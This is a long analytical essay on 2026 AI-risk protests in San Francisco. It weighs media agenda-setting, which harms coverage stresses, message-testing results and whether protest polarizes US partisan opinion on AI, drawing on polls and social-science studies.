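A group that has held several protests can also supply spokespeople. Reporters need someone to quote within hours, and the group's members are used to interviews. On the eve of the September march, organiser Max Blair told KTVU that politicians and AI executives were starting to push for restraint but that "we need a groundswell of public support". His comment presented several separate news stories as a reason to join a campaign.

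Finally, a group can have a demand ready. The organisers of the July march wanted the head of every major AI company to commit to pausing if all the others credibly did the same. In September, Amodei made a related call for companies to coordinate the pace of development. The dates alone don't show who influenced whom. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had already responded favourably to the idea of a collective pause in January, before the year's first march, but Michaël Trazzi had gone on hunger strike outside Hassabis's offices the previous September.

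### Whether experts could do this without protest

Sceptics can accept that events need interpreters and still doubt that protesters should fill that role. The environmental groups that testified about the *Exxon Valdez* didn't have to block a road to be heard, and the Patriot Act's supporters were already in government. The events of 2026 also support the sceptics. Within about two days of Coxon's post, Senator Ted Cruz had called the risk "scary as hell", and a former British Treasury minister had called for a treaty on superintelligence. Lichtenberg says Coxon's warning and the anger over data centres led to the political response, and doesn't mention protest.

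Defenders of protest can reply that insiders also have limitations. People suspect AI company employees of marketing, and the July letter asked the government only to support tools for "deliberately pacing" development, which is milder than a pause. These are reasons not to rely on employees, but they are weaker reasons to rely on protesters, because university researchers have no products to sell and an ordinary campaign organisation can make a stronger demand than the letter did.

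Only a crowd can show that many members of the public care enough to turn up, which is an advantage of protest if the crowd is large. When a post gets 100 million views but only dozens of people march the following week, a politician may conclude that voters are not very worried after all.

San Francisco's September march was smaller than those in March and July, so attendance there also doesn't support the idea that small protests steadily build a larger movement. The October walkout spread much further, but its organisers had gained their experience in other movements. That suggests organising skill matters, though campaigners may be able to draw it from other movements instead of spending years on small AI protests.

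Stigma is a further risk if people come to associate an incident with the protesters who explain it. The September march was lawful, so this risk was probably small. A blockade would be riskier because coverage could shift from the AI system's failure to the people sitting in the road, as happened with much of the coverage of Just Stop Oil.

Disruption would also bring less benefit at such a moment. Wouters and Lefevere detected no effect of disruption on later coverage in Belgium once they allowed for what was already in the news. After an incident like the attack on Hugging Face, journalists are already looking for people to interview, so a group may get as much attention by responding to them as by blocking an entrance.

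## Which features of AI risk protests bring forward

Someone at an AI protest may tell a journalist about human extinction, layoffs, rising rents and electricity bills, and the journalist may have room to report only one. The journalist's choice matters to groups that campaign on AI risk, because a protest can make people think more about AI without making them think about losing control of it.

### Issues and their features

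News coverage can influence which features of an issue people think of, an effect called second-level agenda-setting. *Agenda setting effects and attitude strength* (Kiousis and McCombs, 2004) distinguishes objects, such as issues, candidates and organisations, from the attributes that make up their image. Coverage can make an object more prominent in people's minds, as in the Chapel Hill study, and can also make some of its attributes more prominent than others. If AI is the object, its attributes include its effect on jobs, its use of electricity and the possibility that it escapes human control.

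The features that journalists stress also seem to matter more when people judge the issue. Kim, Scheufele and Shanahan (2002) compared news coverage of a local development plan with residents' opinions of it. Features that got more coverage were more prominent in residents' minds and had more influence on whether they approved of the plan. *Attribute Agenda Setting, Priming and the Media's Influence on How to Think* reports a similar result for television news about a South Korean plan to move the country's administrative capital. Both studies matched coverage to survey answers, so journalists may partly have been following what people already cared about. If the pattern holds for AI, people who read mostly about data centres will judge a proposed AI law largely by its effect on their electricity bills.

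Second-level agenda-setting overlaps with framing. Weaver (2007) quotes Robert Entman's definition of framing as making some aspects of something more salient to promote a particular view of the problem, its cause, its morality or its remedy. Scheufele (2000) describes a proposal to treat framing as an extension of agenda-setting. But two articles can stress the same feature and frame it differently. One article about layoffs may blame companies for replacing their staff, while another advises workers to learn new skills. Both make readers think of jobs, but only the first gives them a reason to join a march. Many people already seem to favour the second frame. In focus groups that Trippenbach and colleagues describe, participants cared deeply about jobs but often thought retraining was their own responsibility.

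### What five reports put first

A count of five reports on three lawful protests in San Francisco in 2026 shows how much the leading feature can vary. Hunter, Financial Express (2026) and Hindustan Times' *Over 200 protesters march to OpenAI, Google DeepMind offices demanding AI regulation* covered the July march. Africanews covered the September march, and KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now:’ Bay Area Activists Rally Outside OpenAI Headquarters* (2026) covered the October walkout.

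| Report | Subject of the opening sentence | First harm or grievance | Others mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunter | The companies' race to build the most powerful AI | Being killed by AI, on a sign | |
| Financial Express | A march on AI companies while technology workers lose their jobs | Job losses | Rents, existential risk, environmental harm, low-quality AI content |
| Hindustan Times | A demand to regulate AI and halt its progress | Low-quality AI content, on a poster | Developers' poor understanding of their own systems |
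| Africanews | A call to "stop the AI race" | Uncontrolled AI, on signs | Extinction, energy use, climate |
| KQED | A demand for a pause so that the public and Congress can set rules | The unelected power of technology companies, on a sign | Data centres' use of water |

Each of the five reports mentioned a different harm first, although a sign about being killed and a sign about uncontrolled AI are similar. At least three reports mentioned a threat to human life, and at least three mentioned the environment or natural resources. Two mentioned low-quality AI content, or "slop", and one mentioned jobs and rents. These counts are minimums because a slogan in a photograph is easy to miss.

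The sample came from web searches, and the reports are not fully independent because both Indian outlets drew on the *San Francisco Chronicle*, so it can't show what most coverage looked like. But it does suggest that a demand reaches readers more reliably than the reason for it. Four of the five reports opened with what the protesters wanted or opposed. Three of the four reports on the July and September marches, organized by a group called Stop the AI Race, mentioned a race in the first sentence. That sentence doesn't explain what is wrong with racing, and readers may well assume the problem is the layoffs.

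### More attention to AI, but not to loss of control

Suppose a newspaper publishes 100 articles about AI in June, 20 of which mention loss of control. In July it publishes 200, and 30 mention loss of control. The number of articles that mention loss of control has risen by half, but their share of AI coverage has fallen from 20 to 15 percent.

Whether this helps the cause depends on what its campaigners need. People can learn about the danger from a single article, so familiarity depends mainly on the number of articles. The share of articles matters more for what people think of first when they think about AI, and perhaps for what they would ask a politician to do about it.

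Trippenbach and colleagues found a small rise in searches for "AI extinction" in August 2025. Searches for "AI suicide" rose far more in the same weeks, after news stories linked a 16-year-old's suicide to a chatbot, and the researchers concluded that the interest in extinction was a by-product of the interest in suicide. Searches for "AI regulation" also rose at that time, after staying near zero through the pause letter and the experts' statement on extinction. This was one surge, and search records are volatile, but it suggests that people can become interested in regulating AI for reasons that have little to do with losing control of it.

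### Competition from jobs and data centres

In October 2026, 84 percent of voters in a Reuters/Ipsos poll saw AI as a threat to American workers, while 62 percent told Reuters that AI could get out of control and risk humanity's future. The gap is unsurprising, since a person only has to expect some layoffs to agree with the first statement. Job loss is also much easier to picture, and many people know someone whose job seems exposed.

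Pew Research Center found that 61 percent of registered voters dislike political leaders who support building data centres near them, while 8 percent like such leaders. Forty-three percent dislike them "a lot", which suggests that much of the opposition to local data centres is firm.

The opposition is also well organised. Data Center Watch reports in its summary of *Q1 2026* (2026) that local opponents blocked or delayed at least 75 projects worth about $130 billion between January and March, roughly as much as in all of 2025. It also reports that the number of active opposition groups more than doubled over the same period, to 833 in 49 states. State legislators filed more than 300 bills on data centres in the first six weeks of the year, and Maine came within one House vote of a statewide ban.

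Growth may have slowed since then. Tom's Hardware's *Local opposition blocked 45 data center projects worth $68 billion* (2026) reports Data Center Watch's figures for April to June. The value of disrupted projects was about half that of the previous quarter, and there were 843 groups, only ten more than before. The value of disrupted projects can fall without opposition weakening, because it also depends on how many large projects developers propose. Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* describes governments that now restrict data centres before anyone has proposed one, and a count of blocked projects could miss these restrictions. Data Center Watch sells its detailed reports, so it has some interest in the opposition seeming important.

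AI risk protests are tiny compared with those against data centres. On one weekend in July 2026, people held 142 protests against data centres in 42 states, while the AI risk march in San Francisco that month drew a few hundred people. When Americans think of an AI protest, many probably think of residents opposing a nearby data centre.

### Which messages people find persuasive

Trippenbach and colleagues tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. Three messages covered each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each participant answered 15 questions. Each question showed four random messages, and the participant chose the ones that would make them most and least likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative.

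Messages about jobs scored highest and those about children second, with little difference among the three about children. Weapons of mass destruction did moderately well. Existential risk scored lowest overall and came last or second to last in most demographic groups, though people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth of six.

This method measures which messages people prefer, not how well each message works. Suppose a message about jobs would persuade 12 percent of people to sign a petition and a message about extinction would persuade 10 percent. The jobs message could win nearly every comparison, yet a campaign using the extinction message would collect almost as many signatures. The test also can't show that talk of extinction puts people off, because one theme would rank last even if all 18 messages were effective.

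Three messages are also very few to represent a theme. One message about an AI therapist pulled down the average for mental health. Without it, the theme scored about zero, meaning people chose its messages as best and worst about equally often. A better sentence about extinction might have raised that theme's score too. The participants also answered nine months before the attack on Hugging Face, so the danger may have seemed more abstract than it would a year later.

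Trippenbach and colleagues explain the low score partly by arguing that people become defensive when reminded of death, though they acknowledge having no direct experimental evidence of this for AI. Their own results cast some doubt on it, since weapons of mass destruction also remind people of death but scored higher. They also suggest that people engage more with dangers they can relate to their own lives, which fits the results more easily.

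Critics of extinction warnings worry instead that dramatic stories distract people from harms that AI already causes. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in three experiments in which 10,800 participants read headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, immediate harms or benefits. Those who read about catastrophic risks became more concerned about them, but no less concerned about immediate harms, which worried people more to begin with.

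This is good evidence that one concern does not automatically displace another. It is weaker evidence about news and politics, where space and time are limited. A senator with one hour for AI, for example, has to divide it between issues such as jobs and extinction. The experiments also tested whether extinction distracts people from immediate harms, but campaigners on AI risk have more reason to fear the reverse.

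### A broad coalition or a single message

The main argument for a broad coalition is that it can bring in people who would never march against extinction. Irreplaceable's October walkout reached 50 cities and campuses by appealing to general anger about AI, and data centre groups already exist in almost every state. Trippenbach and colleagues add that laws passed for other reasons could also help prevent a catastrophe. For example, public anger about chatbots and children might lead politicians to require safety tests before release, independent audits and protection for whistleblowers. They compare this with how concerns about air quality, wildlife and energy came together as "the environment".

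They concede that the process could stop at age limits for chatbots, which would do nothing about loss of control. Data centres illustrate the problem. Tom's Hardware describes companies that offer to offset residents' electricity bills or build their own power plants, and Virginia now makes companies pay for transmission lines that only their data centres need. Such measures could satisfy many neighbours without slowing AI down. They may not always work, since many of the new plants burn gas and people now protest against their pollution too.

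When a protest has a single message, it is clearer what would count as success. For example, Stop the AI Race wants chief executives to promise a conditional pause, and anyone can check whether they have. A coalition that wants lower rents, safer jobs and a halt to AI training is easier to appease without granting the halt.

However, having a single demand doesn't ensure that the public will understand it. Few people could state Just Stop Oil's demand, for example. Like Insulate Britain, Stop the AI Race has the advantage of stating its demand in its name, which may explain why the word "race" appeared in so many opening sentences.

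Campaigners can also combine the two approaches by uniting people with different worries behind one demand, as the July march did. But the demand may not help everyone who marches for it. Hindustan Times reports that under the organisers' proposal, companies would stop training larger models but existing systems would stay in use. That would directly address the fear of losing control of a future system. It would leave existing data centres running, and it would do much less for someone whose employer has already replaced her with a chatbot. She might still support the pause, since later models could threaten more jobs, but she has less reason to keep marching if her own problem remains.

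On this evidence, a broad coalition is the better way to make AI salient, while a single message is more likely to keep loss of control among the features people associate with AI. Neither claim has been tested directly. Trippenbach and colleagues measured what people said would make them act, and nobody has followed a coalition on AI long enough to see which of its demands survive negotiation.

### Disruption and the protesters' conduct

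Coverage can stress the protesters' behaviour. At the July march, the organiser led chants that aimed expletives at Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. Financial Express mentioned the chants, but only well after the group's demand and a list of its slogans. A lawful march between offices gives a journalist little to report except who came and what they wanted.

A journalist can write a complete story about a blockade, with an arrest and a padlocked door, without mentioning the cause. CBS News wrote such a story about a Stop AI member's conviction, and the *Guardian* stated Just Stop Oil's demand less often as that group's protests went on. These cases suggest that disruption tends to make coverage focus on the protesters' conduct, particularly once a group is familiar. They are not a fair comparison with the five reports on lawful protests, because the CBS story was about a trial and Just Stop Oil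 campaigned for years. A fairer comparison would use reports from the same outlets on the day of a blockade and on the day of a march.

Protesters' conduct can also make readers curious about the cause, as Wynd Kaufmyn's jailing may have done. A hunger strike depends on the same curiosity, since the striker's willingness to suffer signals how serious he thinks the danger is. But readers learn what the danger is only if the journalist asks him and prints the answer.

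## Whether attention from protest divides the parties

Readers may also infer from a news report on a protest which party the protesters support. If Republicans come to see worry about AI as a Democratic cause, they may turn against it without considering the danger itself. Campaigners on AI risk have good reason to avoid this, because a law that only one party supports is hard to pass and easy to repeal.

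### Three gaps between the parties

Partisan polarization is a growing gap between the positions that supporters of different parties take on an issue. People often also use the word when supporters of one party consider the issue more important than supporters of the other do, or when voters trust one party more to handle it.

Suppose 70 percent of Democrats and 70 percent of Republicans want the government to test AI systems before release, so the parties do not differ in their positions. If half of the Democrats but only a fifth of the Republicans call testing very important, there is a 30-point gap in importance, and Democratic politicians will hear about testing more from their own voters. If most people also think Democrats would run the tests better, there is a gap in trust. A Republican senator could still vote for the tests without angering his supporters, which would be much harder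 if those supporters opposed testing.

Polarization also has to grow, so a single poll can't show it. Researchers need the same question from at least two dates.

### Two routes from protest to division

People may infer which side a cause belongs to from who protests for it. A Republican with no view on pausing AI might read that a climate activist and a trade union official spoke at a rally for a pause. He usually disagrees with such people, so he guesses that he disagrees with them about this too. People could easily draw this inference from the October walkout, because its organisers came from movements like these.

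The other way attention could divide the parties is through politicians. A candidate gains little from taking a position on an issue that few voters think about. Once many do, she can win votes by taking a side, and her opponent may gain by taking the other. The British parties took opposing sides on oil and gas licences while Just Stop Oil was in the news. *Time to Wake Up* (2021) analyses speeches in Congress from 1996 to 2015 and finds that the climate agenda there adapted to news stories and outside events. This supports the idea that politicians respond to attention, though not specifically to attention from protest.

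Protesters have some control over the first route, because they can choose speakers from both parties. They have almost no control over the second, which can operate even if everybody likes the protesters. Executives' warnings or a hacking incident could trigger it just as well.

### Party leaders and climate scepticism

Americans' views on climate change show how far the parties can move apart. In Gallup's polls, the gap between the shares of Democrats and Republicans who worried "a great deal" about it grew from 14 points in 2000 to 49 in 2017. A common explanation is that conservative think tanks and fossil fuel companies misled the public. Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula argue in the Breakthrough Institute's *How Liberal Elites Have Cued Climate Polarization* that Republicans were also reacting against Democrats who called for action.

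*Party Cues in the News* (Merkley and Stecula, 2020) combined nearly 200 opinion polls into a measure of climate scepticism and used software to track which politicians appeared in climate news. At times, Democrats appeared in more than half of the stories, and at least 90 percent of their messages supported climate science or action. The share of stories featuring Republican politicians had fallen to less than a tenth by the end of the period. Al Gore, the former Democratic vice president, appeared in more than half of Fox News Channel's climate stories in 2007, the year after his documentary came out. Scepticism among Republicans polled tended to rise after Democratic messages became more common.

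The timing alone is weak evidence, because something else, such as a recession, could have made Republicans more sceptical in the same years. Merkley and Stecula therefore ran an experiment with 3,000 Americans. Republicans who saw a message from Democratic politicians endorsing climate science became more sceptical of it, but the experiment does not show how long the effect lasts or how much of the 49-point gap it explains.

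Republican leaders contributed too. Under President George W. Bush, fewer than 20 percent of Republican messages cast doubt on climate science. In Barack Obama's second term, more than 40 percent were "anti-climate", a wider category that includes opposition to climate policy, so the figures aren't directly comparable. Merkley and Stecula still see a notable shift.

Leaders have this influence on only some scientific questions. *Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)* (Tesler, 2017) found that conservatives' doubts about climate change depended heavily on how much political news they took in, while their doubts about evolution did not. Many people's views on evolution come from their religion. Few people have a comparable guide to whether engineers can control an advanced AI system, so AI is probably more like climate change in this respect.

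This evidence fits the route through politicians better than the one through protesters. People knew Gore was a Democrat, but a stranger sitting in a road has no obvious party unless a journalist or politician links them to one.

### The HPV and hepatitis B vaccines

The legal scholar Dan Kahan and the psychologist Asheley Landrum think that first meeting an issue through political conflict can divide people who would otherwise have agreed. Their *A Tale of Two Vaccines* (2017) compares the vaccines against human papillomavirus (HPV) and hepatitis B, sexually transmitted viruses that cause cervical and liver cancer respectively. American states required the hepatitis B vaccine for schoolchildren with little opposition. After the FDA approved an HPV vaccine in 2006, dozens of state legislatures considered requiring it too, and over the following years all but one rejected the requirement.

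Kahan and Landrum blame decisions by the manufacturer, Merck. It sought fast-track approval, which limited the vaccine to girls at first and led to headlines about promiscuity. Merck also paid for a lobbying campaign in the state legislatures instead of leaving the matter to state health boards, which normally decide on school vaccines. The women's group it hired was known for supporting sex education and opposing restrictions on abortion. Merck also agreed to give money to the Republican governor of Texas, Rick Perry, who ordered vaccination for school enrolment. The legislature overturned his order.

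Many parents therefore heard about the HPV vaccine as a fight between religious conservatives and feminists. According to Kahan and Landrum, they would otherwise have heard about it from their children's doctor, as parents did with the hepatitis B vaccine. Conservative religious groups had promised not to oppose the HPV vaccine if it stayed voluntary.

An experiment by Kahan, Braman and colleagues, in *Who fears the HPV vaccine, who doesn't, and why?*, supports part of this account. It tested how people's cultural values affected their view of the vaccine's risks. Participants read arguments from invented experts. Participants with opposing values moved further apart when each expert took the side usually taken by people with that expert's apparent values. The division disappeared when the experts swapped sides. Kahan adds in *A Risky Science Communication Environment for Vaccines* that news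 reports presenting the vaccine as a dispute between groups also increased polarization.

The comparison between the two vaccines is weaker evidence than the experiment. Kahan and Landrum say the FDA approved the hepatitis B vaccine in the late 1990s, but the FDA first licensed one in 1981, and federal health officials recommended vaccinating all infants in 1991. Hepatitis B also spreads through blood and from mother to baby, so parents have little reason to think about sex when their newborn is vaccinated against it. They may well think about it when their 11-year-old daughter gets the HPV vaccine, which might therefore have caused a dispute even if Merck had done nothing unusual.

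Kahan and Landrum also point out that over 90 percent of young teenagers had the hepatitis B vaccine while politicians were arguing about HPV. But many states required the hepatitis B vaccine for school, so parents could have disliked it and still complied. The HPV dispute also went on for years, so it is hard to tell whether the first impression or the continuing argument did the damage. They answer the charge of hindsight fairly well, since health experts warned at the time that Merck's approach would cause a political fight.

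The vaccine case is an imperfect comparison for AI protest, because Merck's campaign was lobbying and most Americans had heard of AI's dangers before they encountered an AI protest. It is more relevant to a specific demand that few people have heard of, such as a halt to training more powerful systems. If most voters first hear of that demand from one party's candidates, the other party's supporters may reject it even though they share the worry behind it.

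### How far the parties differ on AI

There was hardly any difference in general concern in 2025. A Pew survey that year, cited in GZERO Media's *AI will be on the ballot in the 2026 midterms* (2026), found that 50 percent of Republicans and 51 percent of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. That December, Russell, Smith and Cousens (2025), in *Views of AI and data centers*, found similar support for more AI regulation in both parties. Later polls asked about different things:

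| Date | Poll and question | Result | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Pew, more concerned than excited | Republicans 50%, Democrats 51% | Position (general attitude) |
| April 2026 | Fox News, opinion of AI | 53% of Republicans favourable, 61% of Democrats unfavourable | Position (general attitude) |
| April 2026 | Fox News, party that would handle AI better | Democrats 51%, Republicans 46% | Trust |
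| July 2026 | Pew Research Center, party people agree with on AI policy | 51% neither | Trust (roughly) |
| October 2026 | Pew Research Center, very important to their vote | Republican supporters 34%, Democratic supporters 54% | Importance |
| October 2026 | Reuters/Ipsos, stricter regulation | Republicans 61%, Democrats 80% | Position (policy) |
| November 2026 | CNN, House vote of people who called AI crucial | Democratic 66%, Republican 31% | Importance (indirectly) |
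| November 2026 | CNN, party trusted on AI | 43% neither | Trust |

The 1-point gap in the first row and the 19-point gap in the sixth come from different questions, so they don't show that the gap grew. Pew asked how people felt, while Reuters/Ipsos asked about a law, and a Republican can worry about AI but distrust government regulation. Majorities in both parties also supported stricter rules, though the majorities differed in size.

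YouGov's question about AI ending the human race is better evidence, because its wording stayed the same. Between 2023 and September 2026, concern rose by 19 points among liberals but hardly changed among conservatives. So opinion seems to have polarized, at least by ideology. But the pattern differs from the one Merkley and Stecula describe, because conservatives did not become less worried, although their concern might otherwise have risen.

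Perhaps two-thirds of the 20-point gap in importance reflects Democratic supporters' higher ratings in general. They gave higher ratings than Republican supporters to 12 of the 16 issues on Pew's list, and the share calling an issue very important was on average about 13 points higher among them. AI still mattered more to Democratic supporters, ranking ninth for them and 12th for Republican supporters.

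CNN's result has the same problem. Suppose 520 of 1,000 voters chose a Democrat for the House and 460 chose a Republican. Since 23 percent of voters called AI and data centres crucial, CNN's percentages would mean that about 29 percent of Democratic voters and 15 percent of Republican voters did, a gap that could exist even if AI changed no votes.

Neither party had clearly won the public's trust on AI by November. Fox News's result was within the margin of error, and nearly all of its respondents picked a party, though fewer might have done so if the poll had encouraged them to say "neither". Data centres may be an exception, because NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge* (2026) describes a poll that gave Democrats a 21-point advantage on AI data centres among battleground voters. The advocacy group Climate Power publicised that result, so it needs confirmation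 from a pollster with no stake in it.

### Whether protest caused any of this

The dates are evidence against protest as the main cause. Stop AI had carried out its best-known blockades by February 2025, and the parties were still about equally concerned in Pew's survey later that year. Fox News then found a difference between the parties in general opinion of AI in April 2026, three months before the largest San Francisco march. The marches were also small, and few Americans seem to know the groups involved, so protest seems unlikely to have raised concern among liberals nationwide by 19 points.

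President Trump had far more opportunity to influence people. GZERO Media describes orders he signed to speed up the construction of data centres, limit state laws and create a "minimally burdensome" national policy. In September 2026, he publicly rejected calls to slow AI down. Republicans may have followed him, and Democrats may have reacted against him as Republicans did against Gore. In April, 57 percent of Republicans who identified with his MAGA movement viewed AI favourably, compared with 53 percent of Republicans overall, but this difference is too small to mean much. His support for the industry began before the 2025 survey that found no party gap in concern, so it cannot have divided people immediately.

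Growing opposition to data centres could have widened the party gap, and the timing roughly fits. Emerson College Polling's *Opposition to data centers growing* (2026) found that opposition rose from 42 percent in December 2025 to 63 percent in July. It rose by 27 points among people with postgraduate degrees, who lean Democratic, but by only 9 among those with a high school degree. In Pew's October survey, 75 percent of Democratic supporters disliked leaders who backed local data centres, compared with 44 percent of Republican supporters. CNN asked about AI and data centres together, so its 66 to 31 split may mostly reflect the parties' difference over data centres.

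Campaign spending is a less convincing explanation. GZERO Media reports that Leading the Future, a political fund whose backers include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, raised $125 million to oppose candidates who wanted regulation. Its targets came from both parties, though the first was a Democrat, Alex Bores of New York. Its advertisements could have made AI more prominent or made regulation look like a Democratic cause, but nobody has shown that they did either.

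Opposition to the administration can explain much of the gap in how important each party's supporters consider AI. People seem to give problems more importance when the other party is in power. Since 2022, when a Democrat was president, the share who called the economy very important to their vote rose from 65 to 88 percent among Democratic supporters and fell from 92 to 82 percent among Republican ones. About six in ten voters considered Trump a factor in their House vote (CBS News, 2026), and CBS News (2026) calls the election a referendum on him. Voters who wanted to punish his party may have called AI crucial as one more complaint against it.

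Data centres and opposition to Trump together probably best explain the gap in importance and the votes of people who called AI crucial. They are a weaker explanation for the rise in liberals' fear of extinction, since someone can dislike a data centre without expecting AI to kill everyone. Liberals may have become more willing to believe the worst of an industry Trump supports, but no poll has tested this.

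Protests against data centres may have contributed more than marches about AI risk. In 2025, Abigail Spanberger won the governorship of Virginia after promising to make data centres pay their "fair share" for electricity, and New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, later promised to tax them more. Local opposition gave candidates an issue to adopt, which is consistent with the route through politicians. But high electricity bills would have given them a reason to adopt it anyway.

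### Sanders, Bannon and other unlikely allies

Politicians had not divided neatly by party on AI risk. Those who took the danger seriously included Bernie Sanders, a left-wing senator who sits with the Democrats, and the Republican senator Ted Cruz. In October 2025, Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, signed a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed it was safe and the public strongly supported it. A conservative who hears the warning from Bannon or Cruz has less reason to think it is a left-wing cause.

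The vaccine experiment suggests that such voices can help, since the division disappeared when experts took the side people didn't expect them to take. But on climate change, Republican messages were mixed for years, and Republican voters still grew more sceptical while Democrats dominated the news. A few Republican allies may therefore do little if journalists mostly quote Democrats. Protest organisers could invite speakers from both parties, but they can't control which of them newspapers quote.

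### What would separate protest from the other causes

Researchers could use a monthly survey to see whether gaps between the parties' supporters widened after protests, after Trump's statements or when advertising began. The survey would need to ask the same people the same three questions each month about losing control of AI: what their position is, how important the issue is to them and which party they trust on it. It would need separate questions about data centres.

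Researchers would need large samples to detect a change in the gap between the parties. In a poll with 450 Republicans and 450 Democrats, the gap has a margin of error of about 6.5 points. If they interview a new sample of the same size the next month, the gap has to change by about 9 points before they can rule out chance, and a single march is unlikely to change it that much.

Researchers could also compare places, as Streyczek did in Germany. They could track the party gap in areas with a protest, a proposed data centre, heavy campaign advertising or none of these. If the gap widened only where people had protested, Trump's national statements could not explain it.

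An experiment could test whether people infer which party supports a cause from who protests for it. All participants would read the same demand to pause AI training. One group would read that it came from protesters with no stated politics, a second that it came from climate activists and trade unionists, and a third that it came from a crowd including supporters of both Sanders and Bannon. A fourth group would read the demand without any protest, and a fifth would read it alongside Trump's objections. Participants would say which party they thought supported the pause before giving their own view. If Republicans turned against the pause only when they thought Democrats supported it, the problem would be the protesters' apparent politics rather than disruption itself.
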